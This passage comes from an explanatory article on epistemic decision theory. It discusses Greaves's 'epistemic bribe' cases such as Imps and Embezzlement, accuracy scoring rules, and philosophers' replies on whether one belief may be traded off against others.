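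However, it doesn't always give a single answer. If Dennis took a credence of x to indicate a probability of x, every credence would be stable. Schwarz asks whether all stable credences are rationally acceptable, or only those a person could reach by deliberating, or only the best ones, and he prefers the last answer. For Dennis this would leave only 0 and 1, the extremes that Carr found implausible in Leap. But if Dennis took any credence below 1/2 as proof that he was arrogant and any other as proof that he wasn't, no credence would be stable, and mixed acts wouldn't help him.

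### What a one-boxer should make of Charlie

It is hard to see how someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem could reject the evidential verdict on Embezzlement, if she also treats adopting a credence as a choice and accuracy as the only goal. Among many people in Charlie's position with ten files, those who denied the colleague's guilt would have an average penalty of about 1, and those who believed in it about 2.5. Greaves acknowledges that the deniers end up more accurate. Appealing to these results is the epistemic counterpart of a taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that the riches of evidential theorists don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise beyond Newcomb problems.

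The results also depend on how one compares the two groups. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In Embezzlement everyone agrees to measure performance by accuracy, but that doesn't settle which group does better. If an experimenter assigned credences at random after the colleague had dealt with the files, the believers would do better by exactly 1. Sjölander proposes imagining a whole population that follows a given theory, perhaps because of education. If the education came early enough for the colleague to take it into account, the deniers could do better.

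Some evidential theorists would avoid the verdict by appealing to what Charlie knows about herself. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Khan illustrates this by supposing that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Someone who already knows how much she wants a cigarette learns nothing more about her genes by lighting one. Similarly, if the colleague relied on Charlie's respect for evidence, and she can observe it in herself, then her final credence in his guilt gives her no further evidence about the files. The evidential formula would then agree with the causal one, and she should be certain that he is guilty.

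Eells assumed that people have this self-knowledge. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes how they could acquire it by deliberating, and concludes that the two theories agree more widely than philosophers had thought, though not always. Khan finds that in Newcomb's problem Huttegger's method leads to taking both boxes, whatever the details of the process. But the method can fail in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must either stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo, and Death, a reliable predictor, waits wherever he expects her to be. Whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Khan's proofs cover problems with two acts and two states, so they don't strictly apply to a choice among many credences. Still, Charlie's case resembles Newcomb's problem in that one option is better whatever the colleague did, while Dennis, like the traveller,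 has no such option.

A committed one-boxer could reply that this changes the problem. Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that, given her choice, nothing the chooser knows about her own thoughts should change her confidence in the prediction. If Embezzlement includes the same condition, introspection won't help Charlie. The one-boxer would do better to deny that belief is a kind of choice. She can hold that acts are good when they are evidence of good outcomes, and accept Konek and Levinstein's view that credences are good when they fit the world. Their paper doesn't discuss Embezzlement, but their test gives the sensible answer without relying on any view about Newcomb's problem. Charlie's evidence establishes that the colleague is guilty, so if she denies it, she ought to regard certainty of his guilt as more accurate than her own opinion.

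For the same reason, the intuition about Charlie gives little support to causal decision theory. Konek and Levinstein use a contrasting case about action, in which a man with amnesia wakes on a roof with a rifle and sees a despot about to speak, with three other snipers aiming at the despot. If the man has the nerve to shoot, he is probably a vigilante whose plans the despot's guards have discovered, so shooting is evidence that the despot will survive. But shooting would slightly raise the chance of the despot's death either way, from 99.9% to 99.98% without extra security and from about 48% to 49% with it. Someone who thinks that the man should shoot, given that he wants the despot dead, is relying on causal reasoning, since no rule about respecting evidence settles what he should do. Such a rule does apply to Charlie, and it is enough to explain why she should believe that her colleague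 is guilty. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case like Imps, in which denying the evidence would cause greater accuracy.

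## Imps: giving up one certain truth to be right about ten others

In Greaves's last case, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and plainly sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each of them may soon come out to play. They can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out. So if she is certain that a child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and if she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out. Emily knows this. She must settle on credences in C₀, the proposition that there is a child in front of her, and in the ten propositions that each of the others will come out.

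The scores are the same as Charlie's with ten files. Emily's penalty is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and 1 if she denies it. But Charlie's colleague had already dealt with the files, whereas Emily's credence affects whether the children come out. The causal version, like the evidential one, therefore recommends denial. The deliberational version does too, because even once Emily expects to deny C₀, she still thinks that believing it would make the other children harder to predict, so denial still looks best.

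### Letting the evidence go first

Greaves feels torn about this epistemic bribe, but taking it conflicts with the ordinary idea of rational belief. She traces the conflict to epistemic utility being summed over all the propositions, so that gains on ten can outweigh a loss on one. Switching between evidential and causal formulas can't change that. That leaves accepting that Emily should take the bribe, looking for a better version of the theory, or concluding that rational belief, as ordinarily understood, isn't a matter of promoting accuracy.

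Greaves tentatively suggests a side constraint, a rule that limits what someone may do in pursuit of a goal. Emily's evidence would first fix her credence in C₀ at 1, and she would then choose her other credences to maximise expected accuracy. Her credence about each of the other children would be 1/2.

Greaves already needs something like this constraint. Every formula for expected epistemic utility uses the agent's initial credences to assess the alternatives. If Emily's initial credence in C₀ were 0.3, she would expect denying it to lower her accuracy score by 0.3, when her evidence shows that it would lower it by 1. So her initial credences must already take account of what she sees. The side constraint applies the same requirement to the credences she ends up with.

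But accuracy can't justify the second use, because the constraint matters only when obeying it makes Emily less accurate. Greaves would have to assume the respect for evidence that she had hoped to explain. Pettigrew's *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013) also considers side constraints, as one of four ways to treat matching the evidence as a goal alongside accuracy. This position is coherent, but it gives up the idea that accuracy is the only basic good of belief.

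The constraint would also need to cover more than conclusive evidence. In the uneven version of Promotion, Alice has no proof either way about her promotion, so a constraint that fixed only certainties would still let her adopt a credence of 0.625, which she knows is too low.

### Scoring every combination

Joyce and Weatherson had Imps in mind when they argued for scoring every logical combination of the propositions. The bribe makes Emily less accurate about many of these. One is that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily believes her eyes, her credence in this is 1/2, which matches its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence falls to 0, although the proposition is then certain to be true. She becomes more accurate about other combinations. For example, her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out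 rises from 1/4 to 1, and so does the chance that they will.

Joyce and Weatherson average the quadratic penalty over all the propositions built from the 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outside. The average is about 0.2498 if Emily believes her eyes and 0.5 if she takes the bribe.

The second figure is easy to check. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain that ten children are outside and the visible one isn't, when in fact all eleven are. A quarter of the propositions are true in both the situation she believes in and the actual one, and a quarter are false in both, so she is perfectly accurate about these. The other half are true in one situation and false in the other, so she is completely wrong about them, and no coherent credences can be less accurate overall.

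Joyce and Weatherson prove that other proper scores give the same ranking if they average over all the propositions and meet three conditions:

- A credence scores better the closer it is to the truth.
- The score depends only on the credence and the truth-value, whatever the proposition is about.
- A credence in a proposition scores the same as the corresponding credence in its negation.

Under any such score, someone who gives some credence to the true description and none to any description in which the visible child is absent is more accurate than someone who is certain of a false description. Making the bribe bigger by adding more summerhouse children wouldn't change this.

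Their reason for scoring combinations also applies to cases without mind-reading children. Suppose Ankita forecasts one storm for the week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain at all. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, as meteorologists often do, Ankita gets a larger penalty (1.125) than Bojan (1), even though she was right that there would be a midweek storm and he wasn't. Scoring the combinations gives her credit for that.

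The example is a good argument for counting *some* combinations. It is less clear that all of them should count equally, since most are long disjunctions that nobody would consider. Joyce and Weatherson think there may be practical reasons to care more about a few salient propositions, but no epistemic ones. Anyone who disagrees can reject their second condition and give the original eleven propositions enough extra weight that accepting the bribe once again improves overall accuracy.

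### Smaller bribes

Joyce and Weatherson give an example of a bribe that their theorem doesn't rule out. Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, and knows that these are the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain. If the two propositions are independent, this cuts her average penalty over all their combinations from about 0.148 to 0.045. Joyce and Weatherson offer no full reply, but they doubt whether accepting such a bribe is conceptually possible, and they think the intuition against it is weaker than the intuition about Emily.

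It may be hard to get upset about a change of 0.01. But their measure also favours a much larger concession from Emily, as it did from Charlie. Suppose the ten children act independently, and she matches her credences about them to their chances and treats them as independent of C₀. Let h be 1 − x, the amount by which her credence in the visible child falls short of certainty, and let n be the number of summerhouse children. The average penalty is a quarter of the total over the complete descriptions, and that total equals

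1 − 2 × (credence in the true description) + (sum of all the squared credences)

Each summerhouse child comes out with a chance of (1 + h)/2. The squares of this chance and of the chance that the child stays in add up to (1 + h²)/2, which therefore appears once for each child in the expected value of both terms. Putting in Emily's credences of 1 − h in C₀ and h in its negation gives an expected average penalty of

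(1/4)[1 − 2⁻ⁿ(1 + h²)ⁿ(1 − 2h²)]

When n is at least 2, this is lowest at h² = (n − 2)/(2n + 2). With ten children, h is about 0.60, so Emily does best with a credence of about 0.40 that the child she plainly sees is there.

| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each other child comes out | Greaves's total over 11 propositions | Average over all combinations, children independent | Average over all combinations, one die for all ten |
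|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2498 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 2.41 | 0.2496 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.2489 | 0.172 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.2485 | 0.202 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.66 | 0.2526 | 0.274 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain from 0.2498 to 0.2485 is tiny, because even when each child is 80% likely to come out, it is hard to guess exactly what all ten will do. But a theory that maximises expected accuracy must recommend even a tiny gain. With only one or two children, Emily should stay certain, while with more than ten, the best credence falls further, but never below about 0.29.

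The last column covers the case where the children roll a single die and all do the same thing. They then behave like one child, and Emily should believe what she sees. Greaves's own scoring treats one die and ten the same. On Joyce and Weatherson's measure, Emily's credence that a child is standing in front of her should depend on how many dice are in the summerhouse. That seems no more sensible than letting Charlie's belief in her colleague's guilt depend on the number of files. So their measure rules out denying outright that the child is there, but maximising accuracy can still conflict with following the evidence.

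Another of their defences is to deny that beliefs should aim to *cause* accuracy at all. On the view they favour, Emily should have the credences that are themselves as accurate as possible now, whatever else those credences might cause. This is close to the state-based account.

### After taking the bribe

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, so her credence in C₀ is 0 and she is certain, correctly, that the other ten children are coming out. Konek and Levinstein hold that fact fixed and compare credences by how well they fit the world. A credence of 1 in all eleven propositions fits best, with a penalty of 0, while hers has a penalty of 1. She ought to prefer those credences to her own, so she is epistemically irrational. Any other credence in C₀ below 1 is irrational for the same reason.

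Emily couldn't reach the state she ought to prefer. If she became certain that the visible child was there, each of the others would have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her certainty about them would have an expected penalty of 5. Konek and Levinstein accept that taking the bribe is the right *act* if accuracy is all she wants. They compare her to someone with good evidence that her partner is cheating, who might have practical reasons to make herself believe otherwise.

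The verdict needs an extra rule because Emily, who now gives C₀ a credence of 0, expects her new credences to be perfectly accurate. That rule, which Konek and Levinstein call Deference to Chance, is the one that required Alice to estimate accuracy using the chances she knew. Emily's evidence includes the child on the grass, so the chance of C₀ is 1. Konek and Levinstein support the rule with an accuracy argument adapted from Pettigrew: whatever the chances are, estimates that match them have the highest expected accuracy, as calculated from those chances.

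They also say that the principle isn't fully general. A bribe could reward Emily for having false credences about the chances themselves, and deferring to what she then took the chances to be would give the wrong result. To rule out that bribe, the account would probably have to appeal directly to her evidence, which would bring it close to Greaves's side constraint.

Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, raises a different objection. In Roth's example, a pile of mud in a transparent package sits next to several wrapped boxes. If you want the mud, someone will put good presents in the even-numbered boxes, so that you can want the right ones. Wanting the mud seems as misguided as believing that it is a good present. But Konek and Levinstein reject the bribe for belief because beliefs should fit the world, and desires have the opposite direction of fit. Roth concludes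 that they must accept the bribe for desire. Roth thinks a good theory should treat belief and desire alike.

Roth proposes that a belief or desire never becomes better by causing other good ones. Emily then couldn't count the benefits of denying C₀, but Bob's confidence could still count in its own favour when it makes itself true. This gives the intuitive answer, but someone who values only accuracy will want to know why accuracy about the other ten children shouldn't count.

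### Sham credences and mistaken intuitions

Dorst describes two other replies in a review of *Epistemic Consequentialism*, a 2018 collection edited by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn. One is by Joyce, who holds that credences are "for using, not for choosing". People use them to make estimates and decide what to do. Emily might choose a credence of 0 in C₀ for its effects, but Joyce calls this new credence a sham because she would still want to act as if the child were there. She wouldn't, for example, throw a heavy ball across that bit of grass.

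Joyce makes this precise by requiring credences to be ratifiable, meaning that if you suppose you will adopt them, no others have higher expected accuracy. This requirement resembles the deliberational version but gives the opposite verdict. If we suppose that Emily will deny C₀, the other children are coming out, and a credence of 1 in C₀ would be more accurate. The test doesn't account for how actually switching to that credence would change what the children do.

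Dorst has two objections. The first is that a person can have a credence of 1/3 in something without being certain that her credence is exactly 1/3. If we suppose that she is in this state of mind, an otherwise identical state that included certainty about her credence would have higher expected accuracy. So her credence fails Joyce's test even though it is genuine.

The other objection is that if credences are for guiding action, we shouldn't need accuracy arguments to criticise incoherent ones. We could point to what they lead people to do. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both X and not-X would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if X is true and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is false, and would lose 20 cents either way. Philosophers knew this argument long before Joyce offered one based on accuracy.

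In his chapter in the same collection, Pettigrew argues that Konek and Levinstein's reply fails, and he accepts that Emily should take the bribe. He attributes the contrary intuition to a rule of thumb. According to Roth's summary, people judge a belief permissible when the evidence supports it. This usually works because beliefs rarely affect the facts, but it goes wrong in cases like Imps. Daniel J Singer gives a similar explanation in *Right Belief and True Belief*, according to a review of the book. He says people assume that "truth begets truth" and so treat a belief as right whenever it is true.

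Roth thinks Pettigrew has the wrong rule of thumb. Suppose all the evidence shows that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you can't bring yourself to believe it. Your evidence supports the claim "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe that he is". Pettigrew's rule implies that believing this should seem fine, but it seems absurd. Pettigrew could amend the rule to judge a belief by what your evidence would support once you held it. Believing the claim about Artie would refute it, while Emily would still have the child in plain view after denying that it was there. The amended rule therefore fits both intuitions. But it looks much like the test that Konek and Levinstein regard as the correct account of rationality, so Pettigrew would need an independent reason to call it a mere rule of thumb.

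### Whether one belief may ever pay for another

Some philosophers reject such trade-offs. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, compares them to sacrificing one person for the benefit of others. In one of his examples, an atheist scientist can get a grant only by sincerely believing in God, and the research it paid for would give her many true beliefs. Berker thinks those true beliefs would give her belief in God no epistemic support. He holds that a belief's epistemic standing never depends on whether it promotes truth about *other* propositions.

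Joyce and Weatherson reply that a ban this strict would protect incoherence. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Moving both to 0.5 would make him more accurate overall whether or not it rained, but it would make one credence less accurate. If that trade is forbidden, Bojan can refuse to change his credences. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that every argument for coherence would fail in the same way. Berker's defenders could say that Bojan should be coherent for some other reason, but they would then have to say what it is.

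Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism: Haters Gonna Hate*, questions the comparison with persons. Even the moral philosophers most concerned with the separateness of persons allow some trade-offs. John Rawls would deny extra wealth to the best-off if it did nothing for the worst-off. An absolute ban on trade-offs would forbid giving one person a mild headache to save five billion lives. So even if propositions are separate in the way people are, it doesn't follow that trade-offs between them are always wrong.

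Sharadin also argues that isolated examples mislead, and compares the first scientist with a less capable one whose grant would produce only a few true beliefs about trivial matters. Sharadin thinks the second scientist's belief in God would be even less reasonable, and concludes that the first must have had some epistemic reason for hers, though perhaps not enough. But the difference may be due to practical reasons, since the better scientist has more to gain. Emily's case is a better test. If denying the visible child seems just as unreasonable with a thousand children in the summerhouse as with three, there is no difference in reasonableness for an epistemic reason to explain.

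Philosophers still disagree about trade-offs. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, argues that Berker's objection wrongly borrows its idea of value from ethics. On this view, justified beliefs are the ones people form in ways that lead to truth, but that doesn't commit anyone to promoting true beliefs as a utilitarian promotes happiness. This may save the general link between justification and truth, but it is little help to epistemic decision theory, which does require people to maximise total accuracy.

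Smith (2026) defends some trade-offs for people in special roles. In the mid-twentieth century, anthropologists followed a norm of disbelieving every moral claim about the practices of other cultures. Smith considers the resulting relativism irrational, but thinks it was a necessary step towards ending the Eurocentric bias that had led earlier anthropologists to implausible theories. Such norms have authority because they help specialists pass on knowledge to the public. Emily has no such role, and taking the bribe would improve only her own accuracy.
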